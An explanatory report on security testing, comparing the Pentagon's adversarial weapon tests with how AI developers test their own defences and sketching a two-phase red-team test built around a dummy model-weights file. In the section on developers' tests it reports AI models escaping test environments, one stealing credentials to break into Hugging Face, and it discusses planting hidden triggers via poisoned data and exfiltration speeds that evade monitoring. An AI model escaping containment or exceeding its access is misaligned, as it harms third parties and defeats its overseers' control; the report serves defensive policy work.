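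The department justified the restriction by saying that adversaries could use AI to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The concern has some basis, because each report identifies systems DOT&E judged not survivable, and software could quickly pick out those with no later sign of repair. But the older reports had been public for up to 25 years, so any foreign intelligence service that wanted them could already have copies. The restriction could protect future findings much better than past ones. DOT&E was already keeping the most useful details, such as how the attackers got in, for classified reports.

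POGO found on 17 August that anyone who knew the addresses of the removed files could still open them on the same website, and it published an archive of links to the annual reports and the oversight lists. Viewing the current oversight list also requires a card, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice when DOT&E drops a program.

The Pentagon has removed DOT&E's reports from public view before, taking them off its website after the attacks of September 2001. Tom Christie, the director at the time, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work", and he favoured putting them back. In 2021 the office prepared a restricted edition alongside a thinner public one, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns* (2021) described. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring that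 it also receive an unclassified, unrestricted version of any classified or restricted report the director submits.

That law concerns what Congress receives, so it doesn't by itself require a public website. POGO bases its legal argument on a second statute, which requires the Pentagon to post online the reports it must by law submit to Congress. If POGO has read that statute correctly, putting the reports behind a card reader breaks the law regardless of any security benefit.

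Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth on 12 August, asking him to restore the reports and reverse the staff cuts. They also asked him to answer 26 questions by 26 August, including what analysis was behind the $300 million figure and whether the cuts to the oversight list were due to staffing. Five days after the deadline, Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) still described the collection as restricted and mentioned no reply. No reply appears to have become public since.

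A defence official wouldn't tell Responsible Statecraft whether future annual reports would be public. The next report is due by 31 January 2027 and should be the first to cover a full fiscal year of testing under the smaller staff.

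## How AI developers' security is tested now

Companies that develop advanced AI have no equivalent of the Pentagon's test office. They commission most of their security tests themselves, choose what the tests cover and decide what to publish. No leading developer appears to have published a full account of a test in which attackers pursued a set objective on its network while its defenders, who had not been warned, tried to stop them.

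AI developers usually most need to protect their model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. A thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. Developers also have to protect customers' conversations and unreleased research, and stop intruders from tampering with a model before release.

### Attacks on the company and attacks on the model

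AI developers use the term "red teaming" for two activities. In one, testers attack the company's accounts, servers and offices, much as a military red team would. In the other, they try to make a model misbehave, for example by persuading it to explain how to make a weapon. System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, mostly report the second kind. A model could refuse every dangerous request in such a test even if its weights were stored on a poorly secured server.

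Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, have the same ambiguity. In March 2025 OpenAI raised its top reward for security flaws to $100,000. Two months later Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for ways to get past the safeguards on its model Claude. Only OpenAI's offer was mainly about the security of the company's own systems.

Developers also test how well their models can hack, and several of these tests in 2026 exposed weaknesses in the companies' own containment. Anthropic's news page, *Security*, lists a July report on three cases in which a Claude model got out of a test environment and accessed real systems. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm, had left the environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they had no internet access, and they mistook what they found for part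 of the exercise.

OpenAI's models escaped on their own through a previously unknown software flaw, then used stolen credentials and a second unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, The Record reported. OpenAI confirmed its responsibility five days after Hugging Face first reported an attack, but it may have known earlier, so the five days don't show how long detection took. The escape is good evidence that this particular barrier could fail against a capable attacker who started inside it. But it is a poor measure of how well OpenAI's defenders work, because nobody had planned it as a test of them.

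### The tests that companies commission

Audits are the easiest tests for outsiders to confirm. Anthropic and OpenAI both advertise SOC 2 reports, for which an accounting firm checks whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. Customers can usually read the full report only after signing a confidentiality agreement. Like the review behind a military authorization to operate, a SOC 2 audit doesn't involve trying to get past the safeguards.

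Penetration tests go further. A hired firm attacks a product or part of a network for a few weeks, often using documents and test accounts from the developer. Developers tell business customers that these tests take place but rarely publish the findings, so it is hard to know whether a clean result came from a strong system or a narrow test.

OpenAI has described something closer to an adversarial assessment. *Security on the path to AGI* (2025) announced that the security firm SpecterOps would continuously simulate attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems, partly to improve detection and response. If the defenders don't know when these attacks are coming, OpenAI may already have much of the evidence an adversarial assessment would produce. Outsiders can't tell, because the announcement gave no objectives, times or results.

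Anthropic has been more explicit about whom it expects to keep out. The May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links security to a model's capabilities, called for independent testing by expert red teams. The security level it adopted that month covered attackers such as criminal groups and corporate spies, but not states that specifically target the company. Anthropic could therefore have met that standard and still lost its model weights to a foreign intelligence service. Because the policy names the attackers it covers, readers can judge whether a red team was strong enough to represent them.

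### The Cathedral intrusion

On 26 October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup a few months old, disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in less than 12 hours. Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's disbanded cost-cutting body, founded the company. The Washington Post reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report, and most other press accounts rely on the Post's story.

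*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that AI agents got into Anthropic's systems through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for administration, sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral says the agents reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. It concluded that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations. Cathedral says it minimised its access to data. It informed the software vendors but hasn't named them publicly, for security reasons.

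Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report on the Post's story, gives the fullest version of Anthropic's account. Anthropic says that Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. It says the systems the researchers then reached held some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic informed federal officials and disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed their repairs. It found no sign that anyone else had used the same route.

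Anthropic also says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. A spokesperson quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) says the company shut off access "the same day". Anthropic accuses Cathedral of overstating the danger to national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replies that it followed best practice for security research.

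The two companies disagree mainly about what the intrusion means. Both say that outsiders got into business systems through a supplier's software, and Cathedral doesn't appear to claim that it reached the weights. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request and thought the researchers had found a significant problem that many companies share. He also thought Anthropic could have managed its vendors better.

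Cathedral and Anthropic both have something to gain from their own accounts. Cathedral sells security tools and, according to a US official, recently signed contracts with three federal agencies, so a dramatic result is good advertising. Anthropic benefits if its account reassures customers.

If Anthropic is right about the failed attempts, the 12-hour figure covers only the route that worked, and the whole effort took days. The difference would matter more to defenders than to a determined thief, because defenders would have ten times as long to notice a five-day effort as a half-day one.

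### What the intrusion measured

The intrusion was only partly "uninvited". Chowdhary reports that it happened under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, which gives outsiders standing permission to look for flaws if they follow certain rules. 凤凰网 describes the programme as a bug bounty. Either way, Anthropic doesn't seem to have arranged this attack or known when it would come.

That makes it resemble an adversarial assessment in several ways. The systems were real, and the defenders were free to respond and did. The attackers started outside and, as far as anyone has reported, had no diagrams or login from the company. When the direct route failed, they looked for an easier one, as a real intruder would. A planned test might well have left that route out, because a company can authorize attacks on its own systems much more easily than on a supplier's. One of the weapon tests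 that GAO reviewed also left out a contractor's network.

But Anthropic and Cathedral had not agreed on an objective. If they had agreed beforehand that the agents would try to reach a dummy file stored beside the weights, a failure would have been some evidence that the weights were protected from this attacker. Without that objective, it is unclear whether the agents stopped at the business systems because they could get no further or because Cathedral chose not to try. The second explanation is quite possible, since Cathedral said it kept access to a minimum.

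The two companies also had no shared record. Each has its own, and one accuses the other of leaving things out. In a Pentagon test, observers could compare the attackers' log with the defenders'. A log that both companies accepted would probably have settled the dispute within a day.

The defenders' performance is the hardest part to judge. "Some" of the activity might mean nine actions out of ten or one out of fifty, and it's unclear from "the same day" how long the agents had been inside before the first alert. Anthropic cut the agents off after they had read internal data, which was too late to protect that data but perhaps early enough to protect something more valuable.

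An unnamed US official told the Post that if a new startup could do this, China might not be far behind. That is a fair inference about the business systems, but not about the model weights, because Cathedral's published claims contain no evidence about whether a state could get from those systems to the weights.

### Five questions about each test

The table sorts the tests by whether the company helped the testers, whether its defenders knew about the test, whether the attack imitated a stated threat, whether testers measured the result against something the company must protect, and whether someone independent judged and published the result. Because developers disclose little, the first four rows are partly based on how such tests usually work in other industries.

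| Test | Company helped | Defenders unaware | Stated threat | Measured against an asset | Independent, published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | Yes | No | No | No, against a list of controls | Independent, but usually confidential |
| Outside penetration test | Usually | Seldom | Seldom | Sometimes | Seldom published |
| Red team, in-house or hired | Partly | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
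| Bug bounty | Little | Usually | No | Loosely, through the size of rewards | Seldom |
| Cathedral intrusion | No | Apparently | No | No | No, only two rival accounts |
| Red teaming of a model | Yes | Does not apply | Sometimes | Against harmful behaviour, not company assets | Sometimes |

Testing by a company's own red team comes closest to an adversarial assessment, and it is also the test outsiders know least about. Tests of models are published much more often. Government institutes in the United States and Britain examine some models, and developers report some of the results in system cards.

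A few tests fall between the two kinds. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. It found flaws that could have let an intruder take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, and the public learned about them. The flaws endangered users' accounts, but the test provided no evidence about whether an attacker could steal OpenAI's model weights.

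### The White House commitments

In the United States, the main current commitments come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the accord. Its four layers are controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, or "morally binding" (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*), though federal legislation could follow.

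The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. The dates below are from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
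| 31 January 2027 | Bring basic in-house standards for the controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

None of these commitments requires a live attack test. The companies must hire an auditor by the end of December, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The audit also mainly concerns models. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That wording fits the July escapes, in which a model got out, much better than the Cathedral case, which was a break-in by outsiders. An auditor could probably do everything the White House has announced without trying to break into the company's network.

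A separate executive order from June 2026 lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), this vetting is for national security risks from the AI systems themselves. It could show that a model is dangerously good at hacking, which makes its weights more worth stealing, but not whether the developer can protect those weights from theft.

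### The EU's duties and powers

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act sets binding rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Providers must carry out adversarial testing of these models' behaviour and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. But the Act doesn't require anyone to attack a provider's systems to check that they are adequately protected.

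Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model through the provider's programming interface or to its source code. The article doesn't mention simulated attacks on the provider's network, and a company could reasonably dispute its use to authorize them.

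The European Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, calls for regular red teaming of network and physical access. Signatories must also state which kinds of attacker their security should withstand. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, but signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Signatories may also substitute other measures that achieve the same aim. The code doesn't specify whether defenders should know about the attack or what the red team should try to reach.

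EU law is stricter with banks than with AI developers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, normally requires financial firms that regulators select to undergo a penetration test at least every three years. The test is based on threat intelligence and is run on the firm's live systems.

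## Applying the two phases to an AI developer

The Pentagon's two phases would give AI developers a test similar to the one that European banks already face, and borrowing them makes sense if five premises hold:

1. A developer has something definable to protect.
2. Outsiders can examine its systems without creating a new leak.
3. A red team can imitate the attackers who matter.
4. The red team can attack live systems safely.
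5. An independent body can judge the result.

This argument is an inference from how the Pentagon's tests work. Several researchers have proposed parts of such a test, but none appears to argue for both phases together. The premises needn't hold perfectly, since the third is only partly true even of weapons.

### What researchers have proposed

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND defined five levels of attacker and five matching levels of security. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, level 4 most of capable states' ordinary operations, and level 5 most of those states' top-priority operations. From level 3 upwards, RAND called for an elite outside red team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and employee credentials. At level 4, the team should also try to smuggle data out, starting from the servers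 that hold the weights. RAND did not separate these features into an open examination and an attack on unwarned defenders.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked specifications for top-tier red teaming second among their priorities for cost-effectiveness. The specifications would state the red team's budget and permissions, and when it should work without the security staff's knowledge. They would also set deadlines for repairs and require retests. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests to AI developers. The paper discloses this conflict, and RAND told its independent reviewers about it.

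*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) proposes that the US government lead the attacks. Its precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a military exercise in which an NSA team used publicly available tools to expose weak defences in military networks and critical infrastructure. The tests would start with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three in the second year. By the third year, they could become mandatory for developers with large federal contracts.

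*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues more generally that security audits should centre on active attacks instead of relying only on checklists. Its models for such audits include CBEST and TIBER-EU, the British and European schemes for testing financial firms. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed a $250 million pilot in *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*. Red teams would test how leading developers select training data and refine their models, while other teams worked on defences.

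Between them, these proposals contain most parts of the Pentagon's design. They lack its sequence, which is an open search, then time for repairs, then an attack on defenders who are free to respond.

### What a developer has to protect

A military test needs a mission, so that testers can measure how much an attack hinders it. For an AI developer, the most obvious mission is to prevent theft of the model weights. RAND chose to study weights because they are the product of everything a company spent on computing, data and research. To run the model, a thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power and a description of the model's structure, which the weights themselves may reveal.

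The objection is that weights are only one of several secrets. A later RAND report found that algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress, are much harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A rival could learn a better training method in conversation, without touching the company's servers. An attacker can also imitate a model by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. Some developers publish their weights, so they have no secret weights to steal.

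A narrower version of the premise still holds. A test needs at least one asset whose loss observers can recognise, and model weights are such an asset. But if a red team fails to steal the weights, the company learns little about whether its research secrets are safe.

Even the weights may be in more than one place. RAND warned that researchers might copy them to other servers, leaving untracked copies inside the company. Testers should look for those copies in the cooperative phase, because a red team that found one would prove only that one existed.

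Banerjee and Aarne apply the standard division of information security into confidentiality, integrity and availability, which suggests two missions besides preventing theft: keeping models and their safeguards unaltered, and keeping services running. The measures in the last column are inferences.

| Mission | Example of failure | Can the company undo it? | Most useful measure |
|---|---|---|---|
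| Keep the weights from being stolen | An intruder copies a model | No | Share of the file gone before defenders stop the transfer |
| Keep models and safeguards unaltered | Someone plants a hidden trigger in a model, or switches off a filter | Usually, if a clean version exists | Time from alteration to discovery, and use of the model in between |
| Keep services running | Customers lose access | Yes | Requests served, and time to restore normal service |

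The last mission is the closest to a military one. If a developer normally answers a million requests an hour but answers only 600,000 during an attack, testers can report the loss as they would report delayed flights.

Alteration is harder to observe. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. An attacker could post such documents on public websites and wait for the developer to collect them, so a red team that attacked only the network would miss this route.

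### Why theft changes the measures

When attackers corrupt an air base's loading plans, the staff can reload them from a backup. A developer whose weights are stolen still has its own copy, so it has nothing to restore. It can close the route the thief used, change its passwords and warn the government, but the thief keeps the weights. Testers can therefore learn almost nothing about theft from restoration time, one of the Pentagon's main measures. Detection protects the weights only if it leads to a response before the thief has taken a useful amount, though a later alert still helps investigators.

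Cutting connections can be a better response for an AI developer than it was at the air base, where disconnecting the planning server stopped the flights that the defenders were trying to protect. A developer that cuts its outgoing connections also interrupts service to its customers, but it can reverse that outage, unlike a theft of its model weights. RAND's highest security level prioritizes protecting the weights over keeping the system available.

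Not every alarm justifies shutting down a service. If defenders shut down a popular service every week over false alarms, their managers would soon take away their authority to do it. Testers should therefore record false alarms as well as response times, and find out who is allowed to cut the connection overnight.

### An invented theft of a dummy file

A harmless file can stand in for the weights. Suppose a company fills a one-terabyte file with random numbers and stores it exactly as it stores a real model, with the same encryption, permissions and monitoring. A red team then tries to copy the file to a server outside the company. The file's size is realistic, since RAND noted in 2024 that some leading models were already one terabyte or larger.

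In this invented case, the defenders notice the transfer 60 minutes after it starts and stop it 45 minutes later. The share they lose is

share gone = transfer rate × (detection time + response time) ÷ file size.

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a connection carrying one gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds to move it. The table compares that with a connection a hundred times slower.

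| Transfer rate | Time to copy the whole file | Gone at detection (60 minutes) | Gone when stopped (105 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 45 percent | 79 percent |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 0.45 percent | 0.79 percent |

The defenders are equally quick in both rows and stop the transfer before it finishes. But they lose 79 percent of the file on the fast connection and less than 1 percent on the slow one.

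Whether 79 percent of a model is useful to a thief depends on the model's design. RAND warned that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities in some models, and that a thief could store each number less precisely and still get decent performance. It advised companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the full size. On that assumption, the thief needs only 100 gigabytes, which the fast connection carries in about 13 minutes, more than an hour and a half before the defenders step in. On the slow connection, the thief would need 22 hours and would have about 8 percent of the useful amount when the defenders stepped in.

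By the same calculation, the company would have to hold all outgoing traffic from the storage system to about 13 megabits per second to lose no more than 1 percent of the terabyte in 105 minutes. If the useful size is 100 gigabytes, the limit falls to 1.3 megabits per second. RAND gave a much stricter example for researchers who run their own code on the weights: 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 285 years to transfer. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits were extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would severely harm legitimate work without stopping a thief.

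The slow row generously assumes that defenders notice a slow transfer as quickly as a fast one. Monitoring software often looks for unusual volumes, so a transfer at 10 megabits per second might blend into normal traffic. If nobody noticed it for ten days, the thief would have the whole file. The red team should therefore try several speeds, slowest first, for the same reason that military testers start with their quietest activity.

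The clock in this example also starts late, when the first byte leaves the company. Before that, the attackers must break in, find the file and get the key to decrypt it. An alarm at any of those steps would give the defenders extra time, so testers should time those steps too.

The dummy file must be no easier to reach than the real weights and must have no alarm of its own. Otherwise, the measured times wouldn't apply to a real theft. RAND describes a different use of fake weights, as a honeypot, which is a decoy on a poorly secured server that sets off an alarm whenever anyone opens it. According to RAND, many experts consider honeypots ineffective.

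### Whether outsiders can look without causing a leak

A cooperative assessment of an AI developer would produce a list of ways to reach its model weights, which a thief would want. The testers' computers would therefore become a target, and a small security firm may well be easier to break into than the company it is testing. One of the testers might also be secretly working for someone else.

The Pentagon faces this problem too, but it can rely on security clearances and classified networks. Gekker and colleagues suggest similar precautions for AI developers: cleared assessors, several tiers of disclosure and strict handling of data. They also argue that a company's wish to protect proprietary information shouldn't narrow the test of a high-risk system. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) has matched kinds of outside access to the risks they create, but its work concerns people who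 evaluate models, so it is only a rough guide for testers who attack networks.

The dummy file reduces the danger because testers never need access to the real weights. RAND's level 4 bars third parties from the weights and from the protected systems around them. A company could follow that rule by building a second, identical storage system that holds only the dummy. The testers could also work on the company's machines and leave their notes there. These precautions are inferences, and they don't remove the risk that comes from testers remembering what they saw.

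Excluding outsiders also has drawbacks. On 5 December 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) reported a finding that both companies lack sufficient protection against state-backed hackers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, traces the story to the Financial Times, whose two unnamed sources placed the companies at or just below RAND's level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair criticism of an outside review and a good argument for a cooperative phase.

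### Whether anyone can play the attacker

Banerjee and Aarne give rough sizes for three of RAND's attacker levels. A level 3 group has about ten experienced people and up to $1 million. A level 4 operation has about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million. At level 5, a state may commit 1,000 people for several years and spend close to $1 billion.

A red team of ten working for two weeks does 20 person-weeks of work. The level 4 operation takes about 5,200, or 260 times as much. Gekker and colleagues say that companies can generally hire teams to imitate level 3 and some level 4 attackers, but that no commercial service can fully simulate level 5.

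Their remedy is to give the red team some of what a state would have obtained for itself: an employee's credentials, the network access that an unknown software flaw would provide, entry to buildings, and detailed knowledge of the system. This is equivalent to the military's white card, and the test again provides no evidence about how hard it would be to get in.

AI tools may narrow the gap in labour. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI in 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic also relied on AI agents. Ten people can therefore do more than ten people could before, including ten people working for a thief.

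Even with money and tools, a developer still needs to know whom to imitate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have. It also found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one leak of a leading model, but its example was a Meta model that spread online, which reveals little about how a spy would break into a well-guarded server. Anyone profiling a likely weight thief would have to rely mostly on thefts of other things, and government teams are better placed to do this.

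The choice of level matters as much as the team's skill. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve level 5 security. According to Faisal, Anthropic wrote in an August 2026 risk report that sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of unknown flaws were outside the scope of its safeguards, and that no leading developer could stop them. A level 5 attack on such a company might reveal some useful routes, but it would almost certainly succeed, so the verdict would be no surprise. This too is an inference, but a better plan would be to start at the level the company says it can withstand and then move up one.

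### Whether testers can attack live systems safely

Banerjee and Aarne warn that tampering with a real training run in a live attack could corrupt the model irreversibly and waste millions of dollars' worth of computing. They would instead test on isolated computers, using copies of the training process and representative versions of the model. They admit that this sacrifices some realism and that they are unsure whether enough would remain.

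Theft is safer to test than tampering, because a red team can copy a dummy file by only reading from the storage system but has to write to it to poison a model. A company could therefore test theft on its live network and test tampering on a replica. The live test would still carry some risk, since simple scans have shut down parts of weapon systems. An engineer who knows the network should be able to halt the test at any time.

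Banerjee and Aarne would give the attackers every advantage in the first round on the replica, including full access and knowledge of the defences, and take some away in each later round. The round in which the defenders first succeed shows how large an advantage they can withstand. But the defenders will have learned from the earlier rounds, so some of their apparent improvement may come from practice.

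Testing can also harm people outside the company. If a red team used AI agents against a developer, the agents could reach outside systems by mistake, as happened in the Claude tests that Anthropic reported in July 2026. A realistic attack may also go through a supplier's software, as Cathedral's did, and the developer has no right to let anyone attack that software. If the supplier refuses permission, the developer could give the testers the access they would have gained by breaking into it.

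### Whether anyone independent can judge the result

A company that hires its own red team can choose an easy target, end the test early or withhold the report. Gekker and colleagues propose rotating assessors, separating auditing from advice and giving the government authority to make spot checks. These safeguards matter because qualified firms are scarce, and a firm that depends on a few large clients has a reason not to upset them.

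Banerjee and Aarne propose instead that intelligence agencies lead the attacks on networks while specialist firms attack the models. The agencies have the knowledge and don't need the company's money. But the government also buys from these companies, and foreign customers may not trust its verdict. Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results and share only anonymous lessons with other participating developers, so customers and the public would learn nothing about any particular company.

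The Pentagon's experience suggests that an outside judge would most need the test office's powers to approve the plan beforehand and see the data afterwards. With those powers, the judge could notice that a red team had skipped most of its planned attacks, even if the judge could not stop the company from releasing a model. The test office kept its legal powers in 2025 but lost most of its staff, so the judge would also need a budget that neither the company nor its allies could easily cut.

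An outside judge matters more for an AI developer than for most companies. A bank that loses money bears much of the loss, and a commander whose planning system fails has to fight without it. But if someone steals an advanced model and uses it to attack hospitals, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in how well the developer guarded it. The developer's own standard for an acceptable result may therefore be too lenient.

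### One company in three roles

In a weapon test, a contractor builds the system, a military unit uses it, and several organisations defend it. An AI developer does all three jobs. Its engineers build the storage system, its researchers use it every day, and its security staff protect it.

An AI developer can repair a weakness without renegotiating a contract, and the engineers who understand the system work in the same building as its defenders. But an engineer who helps the testers in the first phase may be on duty in the second, and will remember which routes the testers found. The managers who would have to pay for a repair may also be the ones who decide whether the weakness was serious.

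A weapon program tests the version that units will receive, but a developer's network changes every day and has no delivery date, so the test needs another trigger. The company could hold the test before it starts storing a model that it considers much more dangerous to lose than its existing ones.

### A sketch of both phases

The following plan is for an invented company that stores its weights with a cloud provider. The last column separates published ideas from inferences.

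| Element | Cooperative phase | Adversarial phase | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All routes to the weights, including suppliers and stray copies | Theft of the dummy file on the live network; tampering on a replica | Replica from Banerjee and Aarne; the rest is inference |
| Starting positions | Every level of access, including the storage servers | Outsider with a customer account, nearsider on the office network, insider with a researcher's login | Server and employee access from RAND; positions adapted from the Pentagon |
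| Who knows | Everyone involved; defenders note alerts without acting | One director, one lawyer, one engineer and a contact at the cloud provider | Secrecy from Gekker and colleagues; the list is inference |
| White cards | None at the start | A login if the break-in fails, a simulated software flaw, and a breach announced if nobody notices one | Simulated flaw from Gekker and colleagues; the rest from the Pentagon |
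| Repairs | Two weeks for urgent faults, four for serious ones, then a retest | The same | Deadlines are examples from Gekker and colleagues |
| Data | Every attempt, failed or successful, and how far it led | Times of each step, transfer rate, share gone, alerts, responses and false alarms | Adapted from the Pentagon; share gone is inference |
| Published | Number of serious faults found, and number still open | Attacker's level, starting position, outcome and share gone | Inference |

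The cooperative phase could last four weeks. Testers would work inwards from the internet and outwards from the storage servers. For the outward search, RAND suggests blue-dye testing, in which software placed beside the weights keeps trying to contact the outside world, while people look for less obvious exits by hand. RAND also wants testers to examine each layer of defence as if all the others had failed. A breach of one layer counts as a failure even if the next would have stopped the thief.

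The company would then have six weeks for repairs, which covers the four-week deadline and leaves two weeks for retests. The attack would follow sometime in the next three months. The security chief would know this window, because someone has to plan for the extra work, but not the date. This is a compromise, because the defenders report to the chief and may sense that something is coming, but few companies would let strangers attack them without telling the person in charge of security.

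A company that finds an intruder near its weights ought to call the police or the FBI, and the test should show whether its staff would. The director and the lawyer, who would know about the exercise, would have to intercept that call before it starts a real investigation and record when the defenders tried to make it.

The red team would spend its first two weeks trying to break in unaided. If it failed, the engineer would hand over a researcher's login, and the failed attempts would stay in the record. After that the team would look for the dummy file and try to copy it, slowly at first. If the defenders had noticed nothing by the last week, an observer would tell them about the breach so that testers could at least time the response.

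Another observer might announce during an exercise on the replica that someone had altered a model six weeks earlier. The staff would have to work out which later versions descended from it, find a clean version and decide what to tell customers. The exercise would not test whether they could discover the alteration, which is the hardest step, but it would show whether the company could recover once it knew.

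Publication is the hardest part of the plan to get right. Publishing the routes testers used would help thieves, but if the company publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell a demanding test from an easy one. A short statement might be enough: "A level 3 team with a researcher's login copied 12 percent of a dummy model before defenders stopped it. The company has since closed the route, and testers have checked the repair." The independent body would write the statement and publish it after the retest, to avoid revealing a weakness that was still open. Thieves would still learn that insiders are a promising way in, but capable ones would probably have guessed that already.
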